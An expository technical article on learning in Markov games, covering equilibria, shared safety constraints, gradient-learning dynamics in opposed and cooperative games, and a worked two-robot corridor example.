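# Learning in adversarial and cooperative Markov games: how interaction changes safety and reward inference

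## Markov games, shared constraints and equilibria

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is a mathematical model of several agents who act at the same time, step after step, in a shared environment. Each agent's reward, the harm it causes and the next state of the environment can all depend on every agent's action. Examples include cars at a junction, transmitters on a radio channel and players in a team sport. Machine learning researchers use the model to study multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error while other agents do the same. This interaction affects whether learning converges, whether a shared safety limit can be guaranteed, and how much an observer can infer about the agents' aims.

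### One agent, with and without a cost limit

The model for a single agent is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward function assigns a number to each state-action pair. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

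A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. It can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or it can give each action a probability. The value of a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from it:

V(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

E stands for the expected value, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. One can also read γ as the probability that play continues after the current move. Some authors instead add up rewards over a fixed number of steps or take the long-run average per step, and the definitions below apply to those cases with small changes. Every Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, so a lone agent concerned only with its reward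 never needs to randomise.

A constrained Markov decision process represents safety requirements with a cost function c(s, a), separate from the reward function, and a limit α. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value among those whose expected total cost C(π) is at most α. Under this constraint, a randomised policy can do better than any deterministic one. Suppose that a safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, a risky one has reward 1 and cost 1, and the limit is 1/2. The best policy takes the risky action with probability 1/2.

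The example also shows that a limit on expected cost can be weak, since the agent incurs the full cost in every second run. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, distinguish methods that enforce a constraint at every step from methods that allow temporary violations as long as the average stays within bounds. They consider the second kind suitable for managing resources, where a brief spike does little damage. It is clearly less suitable for preventing collisions between vehicles.

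### From Shapley to Littman

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the model with several decision-makers. He analysed two players with opposed interests whose moves jointly determine the payment and the probability of each next state, and he assumed that play eventually ends with probability 1. Hoffman and Karp (1966), in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, dropped that assumption and gave an algorithm that converges to a solution. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2021), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, credit Fink and Takahashi, who worked concurrently in 1964, with proving that an equilibrium exists for any finite number of players with any mixture of interests.

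The model reached machine learning three decades later. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, objected that reinforcement learning theory assumed a stationary environment, whose rules do not change over time. Other agents could be included only as part of that environment, with fixed behaviour. He proposed using Markov games instead and adapted a standard learning algorithm to the two-player case.

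A Markov game has n agents and a set of states. At each step, every agent i picks an action aᵢ, and these actions form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The transition function P(s′ | s, a) and each agent's reward function rᵢ(s, a) take the whole joint action as input, so the value of agent i, Vᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ), depends on every agent's policy. With one agent, the model reduces to a Markov decision process, and with one state, it reduces to a matrix game, which a table of payoffs describes completely.

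A joint policy gives the probability of each joint action in each state, and there are two ways to produce one. In a product policy each agent randomises on its own, given the state, so that the probabilities multiply:

π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × π₂(a₂ | s) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s)

In a correlated policy, the agents coordinate their random choices, for example through a shared signal. A traffic light lets each direction go about half of the time, but never both at once. A product policy, in which each agent randomizes independently, cannot achieve this, because two drivers who each toss their own coin will sometimes both go. A central controller that runs the whole team as a single agent can use any distribution over joint actions, but agents who decide separately and share no signal can use only product distributions.

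### Opposed, cooperative and potential games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single reward function suffices, which one player maximises and the other minimises. An opponent may be able to exploit a deterministic policy. In rock, paper, scissors, an opponent who can predict the next move always wins, so the best policy plays each move with probability 1/3.

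Littman showed the effect in a soccer game on a four-by-five grid. He trained policies for one million steps, froze them, and then trained a new challenger against each. Two of the policies came from Q-learning, a single-agent method that searches for a deterministic policy, and they lost every game. Two others came from his variant, minimax-Q, which plans for the opponent's most damaging reply and can choose actions at random, and they won 35% and 37.5% of their games. A fully trained minimax policy should break even, and Littman took the shortfall as a sign that a million steps had not been enough.

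To compare outcomes when interests differ, game theorists rely on the notion of a best response: the policy that is best for one agent while the other agents keep theirs. A Nash equilibrium is a product policy in which every agent is already playing a best response. With π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except agent i, the condition is

Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ.

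The Nash gap of a joint policy is the most that any one agent could gain by deviating alone, and it is zero exactly when the policy is a Nash equilibrium. Fink and Takahashi proved that every discounted game with finitely many states, actions and players has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies. A game can have several equilibria, and outside two-player zero-sum games their values can differ. For two-player zero-sum games, Shapley proved that the highest return the first player can guarantee against any opponent equals the lowest return to which the second player can limit the first, so all equilibria have the same value.

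At the other end are cooperative games, in which all agents have the same reward function. They belong to a wider family, potential games, in which a single function Φ of the joint policy tracks everyone's incentives. Whenever one agent changes its policy and the others do not, the change in that agent's own value equals the change in Φ:

Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

In a cooperative game, Φ is the shared value. Markov potential games also include games in which each agent has its own goal, such as some models of traffic congestion. A joint policy that maximises Φ is always a Nash equilibrium, because any deviation that benefited an agent would raise Φ above its maximum, which is impossible. However, a team can also be stuck at an equilibrium with a low Φ when improvement would require two agents to change at the same time.

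### Limits that several agents share

Altman and Shwartz (2000) were the first to study constrained stochastic games with finitely many states and actions, according to Jaśkiewicz and Nowak. Some constraints in these games apply to a single agent, such as a cap on the energy a transmitter may use. Others are coupled constraints, whose cost depends on the joint behaviour of several agents. In *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, Alatur, He and colleagues (2023) give collision avoidance at a junction as the standard example of a coupled constraint, since one car's action alone does not determine whether there is a crash.

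A coupled constraint has the form C(π₁, …, πₙ) ≤ α, so the policies available to agent i depend on what the other agents do. A policy that is safe alongside careful partners can be unsafe alongside reckless ones. The definition of equilibrium must therefore include the constraints. In a constrained Nash equilibrium, the joint policy satisfies the constraints and no agent can gain by changing its own policy while still satisfying them. Researchers still commonly pose the safety problem with a shared reward, a single cost budget for the whole team and agents that act separately, and *SafeDiSTL* (2026) starts from this formulation.

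### What independence would require

The opposite case needs a precise statement, since "independent agents" often means no more than agents who do not communicate. Suppose that the state splits into local states, one for each agent. The agents are independent in the strict sense if each of them bases its actions on its own local state, and three further conditions hold:

- Separate transitions: P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) × … × Pₙ(sₙ′ | sₙ, aₙ), so that no agent's action moves another agent's state.
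- Separate rewards: agent i's reward depends only on sᵢ and aᵢ.
- Separate costs: agent i's cost depends only on sᵢ and aᵢ, and agent i has its own limit αᵢ.

The game then separates into n constrained Markov decision processes, and each agent can solve its own without any information about the others. Each of the three conditions can fail while the other two hold.

Rewards alone can tie the agents together. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) treats games of this type, in which each player's next state depends only on that player's own state and action but the payoffs depend on everyone. Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues (2008), in *Constrained cost-coupled stochastic games with independent state processes*, illustrate the structure with mobile terminals that transmit to one base station. Each terminal has its own radio channel,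 whose condition no other terminal influences. But the signal of one is interference for the rest, so the amount of information that a terminal gets through depends on how much power the others use. (Their general model goes further and lets the constraints depend on the other players as well.)

Most people think of interaction as coupling through transitions. For example, one driver's choice of road lengthens another's journey. In Littman's soccer game, a player who tries to move onto an occupied square loses the ball to the player standing there.

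A shared constraint can link agents even when nothing else does. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues consider buildings that manage their electricity use separately but draw on a grid of limited capacity. The buildings' transitions are separate, and both rewards and costs are sums of individual terms; the only link is a bound on total consumption. In their simulations, agents that did not exchange information about how tight the shared limit was stayed within the grid's capacity only by postponing demand indefinitely, which the researchers do not count as a solution.

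### Why the environment moves

When the conditions for independence fail, each learner faces a problem that changes while it learns. The reason is visible in a calculation that Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, a set of lecture notes, uses to prove that equilibria exist. Hold the policies of all agents except i constant. From agent i's point of view the others are then a source of noise with known odds, and one can average over them:

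r̃ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ rᵢ(s, a) π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s)

P̃(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s)

Both sums are over all joint actions a₋ᵢ of the other agents. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r̃ᵢ and transitions P̃, and a best response is an optimal policy for it. If there are cost limits, averaging the costs in the same way gives a constrained Markov decision process.

However, all of these formulas depend on π₋ᵢ. When the other agents learn and change their policies, r̃ᵢ and P̃ change too, and the experience that agent i has collected describes an environment that no longer exists. The usual convergence proofs for single-agent learning assume a fixed environment. For this reason, Littman judged that training two Q-learners simultaneously had no mathematical justification, though he acknowledged that it sometimes works very well in practice. The averaged cost also changes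 with the other agents' policies, so an agent that stayed within a shared limit can later be part of a violation without changing its own behaviour.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the direction of the definitions so far by inferring rewards from behaviour. An observer watches an expert, assumes that the expert acts optimally, and looks for a reward function that explains the behaviour. Ng and Russell posed the problem in 2000, and it has been known from the start to lack a unique answer. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. With several agents, the observer can no longer assume that each one acts optimally, only that each responds well to the others. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore study the feasible reward set, which contains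 all reward functions under which the observed behaviour would be an equilibrium.

### Two robots and a corridor

A very small game shows most of these effects numerically. Its payoffs come from a counterexample that Alatur and colleagues present as two matrices, to which we add a story about two robots to make the entries easier to remember. The robots must cross a building, and each chooses between a long detour and a narrow corridor without seeing the other's choice. They share one reward, which is 3 if both take the detour, 2 if they choose differently and 4 if both take the corridor. Both taking the corridor has a cost of 1 because they may collide, and every other outcome has a cost of 0. The expected cost may be at most 1/2.

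The game has one state and lasts one step, so each robot's policy is just the probability that it takes the corridor. This probability is p for the first robot and q for the second. Under a product policy, the robots randomise independently, so the probability of each joint action is the product of the probabilities of the two robots' actions.

| Joint action | Probability | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
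| Both take the detour | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 3 | 0 |
| Only the first takes the corridor | p(1 − q) | 2 | 0 |
| Only the second takes the corridor | (1 − p)q | 2 | 0 |
| Both take the corridor | pq | 4 | 1 |

The expected reward is the sum of each reward times its probability:

3(1 − p)(1 − q) + 2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q + 4pq

The constant term is 3. The terms in p are −3p and +2p, which leave −p, and the terms in q likewise leave −q. The coefficients of pq are 3, −2, −2 and 4, which add up to 3. Hence

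expected reward = 3 − p − q + 3pq.

Only the last row of the table has a cost, so the expected cost is pq and the constraint is

pq ≤ 1/2.

This is a cooperative game, and therefore a potential game with the expected reward as its potential. The robots are coupled through both the reward and the constraint, but not through transitions, because there is only one state. Under the constraint, the first robot may enter the corridor every time if the second never does, but must keep p at or below 1/2 if the second always does. The reward for each of the first robot's actions also depends on what the second does. If the second always takes the detour, the first earns 2 from the corridor and 3 from the detour. If the second always takes the corridor, the first earns 4 from the corridor and 2 from the detour.

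Both formulas assume that the robots randomise independently, so that both take the corridor with probability pq. If they can follow a shared signal, they can jointly set this probability, w, to any value from max(0, p + q − 1) to min(p, q). The same addition then gives an expected reward of 3 − p − q + 3w and an expected cost of w.

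## How learners affect one another in opposed and cooperative games

Many reinforcement learning methods, called policy gradient methods, improve a policy in small steps. The agent estimates how its expected reward would change if each action became slightly more likely, then shifts its probabilities in the direction that raises the reward fastest. In a Markov game, every agent can do this for its own reward without seeing what the others do, an approach called independent learning. For a lone agent, sufficiently small steps with exact gradients do not lower the expected reward. With several agents, each step also changes the problem the others are solving, and the result depends on whether the agents' interests are opposed, shared or mixed. The games below have no cost limit.

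### Opposed learners and the spiral in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. At the only Nash equilibrium, both show heads with probability 1/2. Suppose that the players are slightly off, with probabilities 1/2 + x and 1/2 + y. The first player's expected payoff is then 4xy and the second's is −4xy, so their gradients are 4y and −4x. If both take a gradient step at the same moment with learning rate η, and h stands for 4η, the new deviations are

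x′ = x + hy and y′ = y − hx.

The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

(x + hy)² + (y − hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²),

because the cross terms cancel. Every step therefore takes the players further away. At h = 0.1 the squared distance grows by 1% per step and doubles in about 70 steps. A smaller h slows the growth but never reverses it. Players who start at 60% and 50% heads make about five widening loops, and after some 330 steps one of them shows the same side every time. The loops have a simple cause: when the first player favours heads, the second drifts towards tails, the first follows, and the second moves away again.

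Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, derived the same factor for an equivalent game with unbounded variables. They also found that if the players take turns, so that the second reacts to the first's new policy, the distance stays bounded but does not shrink to zero. The average of all the policies so far, however, converges to the equilibrium.

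Developers of programs for very large games had long used turn-taking, where players update their policies one after another, with little theory to explain its success. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) supplied part of the explanation in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*. They studied zero-sum matrix games with an equilibrium that gives every action a positive probability. With turn-taking, the error of the average policies after T rounds is at most proportional to 1/T, while the known guarantee for simultaneous updates is 1/√T. Ignoring constants, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 1/10,000 instead of 1/100.

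Averaging has two weaknesses. Nobody plays the average policy during learning, so the average can be good even if the players play badly in every round. The proofs also require each player's payoff to be convex or concave in that player's own policy. This holds in a matrix game but generally not in a Markov game, where a policy also determines which states the players visit.

### What makes opposed learners settle

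Littman's minimax-Q avoids the spiral because its target does not depend on the opponent's current policy. For every state s, the learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a, b) of the value of each pair of actions. It treats these estimates as the payoffs of a matrix game and computes the best guaranteed result,

V(s) = max over π of min over b of Σₐ π(a) Q(s, a, b).

After each move, minimax-Q shifts Q(s, a, b) towards r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. When this update is applied to all states at once, it shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ, and the only estimate it leaves unchanged is the equilibrium value of the game. Littman and Szepesvári proved in 1996 that the estimates converge to this value if the players keep trying every pair of actions in every state. The learner must see the opponent's actions and solve a small optimisation problem at each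 step. Because the method aims for a guaranteed minimum, it is not designed to exploit a weak opponent.

A different remedy keeps the simple gradient steps but makes one player learn much more slowly than the other. The fast player can then get close to a best response before the slow player's policy changes much, so the slow player effectively learns against a competent opponent. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) proved in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* that this works in zero-sum Markov games, with a number of episodes polynomial in the size of the game and the required accuracy. For an error of ε, their step sizes are proportional to ε^10.5 for the slow player and ε^6 for the fast one. If the constants are equal, the slow player's steps are about 30,000 times smaller at ε = 0.1.

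The guarantee covers only the slow player, and only the average quality of that player's policies over the run, not the quality of the last policy. A second run with the roles exchanged yields a policy for the other player. The players must also agree beforehand on who will be slow, so their learning is not quite independent.

Entropy regularisation removes the spiral by changing the game itself. Each player receives a bonus of τ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of randomness that is highest when all actions are equally likely. In matching pennies, close to the equilibrium, the bonus adds −4τx to the first player's gradient and −4τy to the second's. A simultaneous step then multiplies the squared distance by

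(1 − hτ)² + h².

With h = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, the factor is 0.9901, so the squared distance now halves in about 70 steps. The factor stays below 1 only if h is less than roughly 2τ, so a larger step size needs a stronger pull towards randomness. This agrees with a result cited in *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) that regularised players converge at a geometric rate even without predicting the opponent's next move, but only under a stricter limit on the step size.

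The bonus leaves the equilibrium of matching pennies unchanged because that equilibrium is already fully random, but it shifts the solution in other games. At τ = 0.5, a player for whom one action is worth 1 more than the other will still choose the worse one 12% of the time. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) calls the shifted solution by its usual name, a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses better actions more often, but not always. *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) shows that the regularised game has exactly one equilibrium for every positive τ, and that τ bounds its distance from an equilibrium of the original game. Reducing τ therefore makes the answer more accurate but learning less stable.

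*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, October 2026) presents an algorithm that combines several of these ideas without assigning the two players different roles. The players see only the states, their own actions and their own payoffs, and they learn during one long run of play. Each player estimates the value of every state and learns a policy for the matrix game that these estimates define. The algorithm changes the estimates only after play has passed through every state at least once, and it limits the size of each change so that the policies can adjust. A regularisation term discourages very small probabilities, and it fades more slowly while the value estimates are inaccurate.

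With high probability, the amounts each player could gain by deviating alone from the policies they actually use at time t add up to order t^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier rate for the same setting was slightly worse than t^(−1/9). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 10⁴ steps at the new rate and 10⁹ at t^(−1/9). If the opponent settles on a fixed policy, the learner also approaches a best response to it, which is not guaranteed with minimax-Q. The main assumption is that play reaches every state from every other within a bounded expected time, whatever the players do, which is false in games with irreversible moves.

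### Shared interests and the choice between equilibria

Agents with a common reward do not chase one another as opposed agents can. In *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) proved that independent policy gradient reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium in every Markov potential game. A change in agent i's policy changes Vᵢ and the potential Φ by the same amount, so agent i's gradient is its part of the gradient of Φ. When all agents update at once, together they take one gradient step on Φ, even though none of them needs to know that Φ exists.

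The rest of the proof resembles the single-agent case. Φ has no sharp bends, so small enough steps never lower it. Since it also has a maximum, the steps must eventually become tiny. At such a point, no agent can improve by a small change to its own policy. In a Markov decision process, a policy that no small change can improve is optimal, provided that the starting distribution gives every relevant state some weight. Each agent faces such a process when the other agents' policies are fixed, so each is close to a best response. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² steps with exact gradients and 1/ε⁶ with gradients estimated from samples.

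It is not always obvious from a game's rewards whether it has a potential. Leonardos and colleagues give a two-state example in which the agents' current actions never affect their current rewards. Agent A receives 2 in one state, and agent B receives 2 in the other. The state stays the same if their actions match and changes if they differ. In the state that rewards A, A wants to match and B wants to differ, so they are playing matching pennies to determine the next state. Such conflicts can't arise if the agents share the same reward function in all states.

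The proof says nothing about which equilibrium the agents reach, and a team can get stuck at a poor one. The two robots show how often this happens. Without the cost limit, their expected reward is 3 − p − q + 3pq, where p and q are the probabilities of taking the corridor. The gradients are

3q − 1 for the first robot and 3p − 1 for the second.

Each robot becomes more likely to take the corridor if the other takes it with probability above 1/3, and less likely if that probability is below 1/3. Adding the two gradients gives 3(p + q) − 2, so the sum of the corridor probabilities, p + q, rises if it starts above 2/3 and falls if it starts below. The difference p − q shrinks in both cases. Robots that start below the line p + q = 2/3 therefore both end on the detour, with a reward of 3, and robots that start above it both end in the corridor, with a reward of 4. Robots that start exactly on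 the line approach a third equilibrium at p = q = 1/3, with a reward of only 8/3, but any small disturbance off the line leads them to one of the other two equilibria instead.

The region below the line is a triangle with two sides of length 2/3, so its area is (2/3)²/2 = 2/9. With starting policies drawn uniformly at random, about 22% of runs end at the worse equilibrium. The share depends on the reward for failing to coordinate. If different choices earned 0 instead of 2, the dividing line would be p + q = 6/7 and the share would rise to 18/49, or 37%, even with the rewards for matching choices still at 3 and 4.

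Learning in larger games can turn out better than the theory guarantees. In a simulation by Leonardos and colleagues, eight agents repeatedly chose among four locations. Each agent earned more at a crowded location, and some locations paid more than others. But if more than four agents chose the same location, all eight moved to a second state with much lower rewards, which they could leave only by spreading out to at most two per location. In all ten runs, the agents learned to split evenly between the two best locations in the normal state and to spread out fully in the bad state. The learning rate was 0.0001, about 10,000 times the largest value the theorem covers. At 0.001, learning did not converge reliably. Leonardos and colleagues left open how far the worst equilibrium of a Markov potential game can fall below the best achievable result.

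### Mixed motives and the limits of computation

Most interactions are neither purely opposed nor potential games, so they have no single value that all equilibria share and no common function that rises with every step. Equilibria also become harder to compute. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a matrix game with arbitrary payoffs is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient algorithm for the hardest of them, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

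One way around this is to let the agents coordinate. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the agents use a shared signal to choose their actions, and none of them would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it and play its own policy. Linear programming finds such an equilibrium quickly in a matrix game. The average joint play of independent learners also approaches one if each learner does almost as well over time as its best fixed action would have done.

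In games with several states, the answer depends on what form the policy may take, as Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*.

| Game | Equilibrium | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One state | Nash | PPAD-complete |
| One state | Coarse correlated | Efficient |
| Markov game | Coarse correlated, rule may change over time | Efficient |
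| Markov game | Coarse correlated, same rule at every visit to a state | PPAD-complete |

If the rule is allowed to change over time, one can start at the last step and work backwards, solving one matrix game after another. With a stationary rule there is no such starting point, because the value of every future state depends on the rule one is trying to find.

Earlier hardness proofs used games in which the players take turns. Only one player's action matters in each state of such a game, so there are no actions to correlate, and a coarse correlated equilibrium reduces to a Nash equilibrium. In July 2026, Farina and colleagues showed that equilibria are also hard to compute in games with simultaneous moves where a single player controls all transitions, even with two players, two actions each and a moderate error tolerance. Their proof translates a logical circuit into a game with one state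 per variable. One player earns 1 for matching the controlling player's action, and so copies it. The controlling player chooses according to which next state is worth more, and the connections between the states reproduce the circuit's gates. A fast method for computing an equilibrium of the game would therefore also solve the circuit quickly, and solving such circuits is PPAD-complete.

These worst-case results show that no method is efficient for all games of this type unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently. A particular game of practical interest may still be easy to solve. The same single-controller games become tractable if the agents can draw one shared random number at the start and use it to determine their whole policies.

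Independent learners face an additional obstacle because they have no shared random number. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, showed that such learners cannot in general reach accurate coarse correlated equilibria in polynomial time if the hardest PPAD problems take nearly exponential time. They also gave an algorithm that comes fairly close to this limit. In a game of H steps, its error after T episodes is of order T^(−3/(3H+1)), so halving the error takes about 2.5 times as many episodes in a one-step game and about 1,300 times as many in a ten-step game. Discounting makes the problem easier because the distant future hardly matters, so the learners can ignore steps beyond some point.

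How much the agents know about the signal in advance also matters. In *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) study a mediator who hands each agent its complete policy before play begins, as a traffic coordinator might send cars their full routes. Suppose an agent can stop and receive 5/4 or continue to a second stage, where the mediator's plan gives it 2 or 1 with equal probability. Continuing yields 3/2 on average, but an agent that has already read its instructions will stop if they lead to 1, contrary to the plan. The researchers avoid this problem by choosing, in every state, an equilibrium in which an agent's payoff is approximately the same whichever recommendation it receives. Their algorithm is efficient for a fixed number of agents, but its running time grows exponentially with that number.

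Some games with mixed interests have enough structure to avoid these barriers. In an adversarial team game, several agents share one reward and a single opponent tries to minimise it. In *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*, Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022) showed how to compute stationary approximate Nash equilibria in polynomial time. The team members take independent gradient steps while the adversary plays a best response to each new team policy. A linear program then computes the adversary's equilibrium policy.

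### Learners that anticipate one another

All the gradient learners so far treat the others' current policies as fixed when they compute a step. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed an agent, LOLA, that takes the other agent's next step into account. With θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' policy parameters, the first agent follows

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

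The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second term, the last factor measures how a change in θ₁ would alter the other agent's learning step, and the factor before it measures how much that step helps or hurts the first agent. Influencing another agent's learning in this way is called opponent shaping.

In matching pennies, LOLA changes the first player's gradient from 4y to 4y − 16ηx and the second player's from −4x to −4x − 16ηy. If both players use LOLA, each step multiplies their squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 − h² + h⁴, which is 0.9901 at h = 0.1, so they spiral inward. This update is the same as extrapolation, an older method that Gidel and colleagues recommend, in which the players compute where an ordinary step would take them and then update using the gradient at that point.

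Shaping has a more striking effect when motives are mixed. Foerster and colleagues tested it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get −1 if they both cooperate and −2 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Each player could base its move on what both had done in the previous round. With exact gradients, ordinary learners ended up averaging −1.98 per round, which is almost constant defection. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, mostly by cooperating as long as the other player did. An agent that accounts for its partner's learning can discover that reciprocating makes cooperation the partner's better choice.

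LOLA assumes that the other agent is an ordinary gradient learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. It also needs to know or estimate that agent's parameters. Later methods relax these requirements. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent observe many successive episodes with learning partners, so it can estimate from experience how its behaviour affects their later policies. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) replaces LOLA's second derivatives with a simpler rule that favours actions good for the other agent when the interaction so far has gone well.

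Anticipation does not help the two robots, however. With LOLA, the sum p + q moves away from 2/3 in the same direction as before, only slightly faster, so 2/9 of random starts still end on the detour. In those runs, each robot correctly predicts that its partner is about to move towards the detour, and this prediction strengthens its own move towards it.

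## What an equilibrium means when agents share a constraint

None of the games in the previous section had a cost limit, so each agent could choose from the same set of policies whatever the others did. A coupled constraint changes this. If the others play π₋ᵢ, agent i can use only the policies in the set

Fᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = { πᵢ : C(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ α },

which grows or shrinks as the others change their behaviour. With several limits, a policy must meet all of them. A joint policy π* is a constrained Nash equilibrium if C(π*) ≤ α and

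Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*) for every agent i and every πᵢ in Fᵢ(π₋ᵢ*).

The equilibrium test considers only deviations that satisfy the shared constraint while the other agents keep their policies fixed. At a constrained equilibrium, every agent may therefore have a better policy that would violate the constraint if that agent alone switched to it.

### The equilibria of the two robots

The robots' shared reward is 3 − p − q + 3pq, where p and q are their probabilities of taking the corridor, and the limit is pq ≤ 1/2. The reward rises with p if q is above 1/3 and falls if q is below 1/3. The first robot's best response is therefore

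- p = 0 if q < 1/3,
- any p if q = 1/3,
- the smaller of 1 and 1/(2q) if q > 1/3.

The second robot's best response has the same form. The pairs that satisfy both conditions are (0, 0), (1/3, 1/3) and every pair with pq = 1/2 and p between 1/2 and 1.

| Equilibrium (p, q) | Reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3.00 | 0 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 2.67 | 0.11 |
| (1, 1/2) or (1/2, 1), the ends of the curve | 3.00 | 0.50 |
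| (0.71, 0.71), the middle of the curve | 3.09 | 0.50 |

Without the limit, the robots could also settle on always taking the corridor, for a reward of 4. The limit rules this out and replaces it with a curve of equilibria where pq = 1/2. The reward on this curve is 4.5 − (p + q), which is highest when the robots hold back equally (p = q).

Although the robots share a reward, they can get stuck at an end of the curve. Suppose they are at (1, 1/2) and would do better at (0.71, 0.71). If the second robot raises q first, the pair breaks the limit. If the first robot lowers p first, the reward drops from 3.00 to 2.85 until the second raises q.

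The equilibrium condition also doesn't favour the safer of two policy pairs that earn the same reward. The robots earn 3.00 at both (1, 1/2) and (0, 0), but they are in the corridor together in half of all runs at (1, 1/2) and never at (0, 0). In the definition, the cost only determines which policies are available, so both pairs qualify as equilibria.

### When an equilibrium exists

In a potential game with a shared limit, a joint policy with the highest potential Φ among those that meet the limit is an equilibrium. This is the same existence argument as for games without a limit. It requires only that some joint policy meets the limit and that Φ and the cost vary continuously with the policies, so it also covers discounted Markov potential games.

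Other games have no common function to maximise. The usual way to prove that they have an equilibrium is to show that there is a fixed point, a joint policy that the agents' best responses leave unchanged. The standard fixed-point theorems require a convex set, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Coupled constraints make this difficult because they can leave an agent with no permitted choices, and the set of permitted joint policies may not be convex.

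Debreu (1952) let each player have its own limits, which could depend on the other players' choices, and proved that an equilibrium exists under two main conditions, as Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) recount in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*. Each player's payoff must be quasiconcave in its own strategy, which rules out separate peaks, and each player must always have a permitted response, whatever the others do. The robots meet the second condition because either of them can always take the detour. With more agents, this condition can easily fail. For example, if two cars are certain to collide, a third car cannot bring the total collision cost back under the limit.

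Rosen (1965) dropped this condition for games in which all players face the same limits, but he required the set of permitted joint strategies to be convex as a whole. The robots' set is not convex, because (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1) both meet the limit exactly, but their midpoint, (3/4, 3/4), gives pq = 9/16, which exceeds it. Agents who randomise independently often face this problem, since the probability of a joint event is the product of their individual probabilities.

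Jordan and Kamgarpour, who also treat shared limits, need convexity only for one agent at a time. For a fixed q, the permitted values of p form an interval from 0 to the smaller of 1 and 1/(2q), which is convex. In general, they assume that each player's payoff is concave, and each cost convex, in that player's own strategy. They also assume that wherever some limits hold exactly, each player can move in a direction that loosens all of those limits at once. On the robots' curve, either robot can do this by entering the corridor less often.

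The following example shows why the boundary condition is needed. Two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, subject to (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2) ≥ 0. The permitted set consists of two squares that touch at (1/2, 1/2). If x₁ is just above 1/2, x₂ must be at least 1/2, and if x₁ is just below, x₂ must be at most 1/2. A best response can jump at this point, but the fixed-point argument requires it to change continuously. If the product must instead lie between 1/111 and 1/11, the set splits into two pieces and the boundary condition holds, so an equilibrium exists by Jordan and Kamgarpour's theorem. Neither of the older results applies, because the set is not convex and player 2 has no permitted response when x₁ = 1/2.

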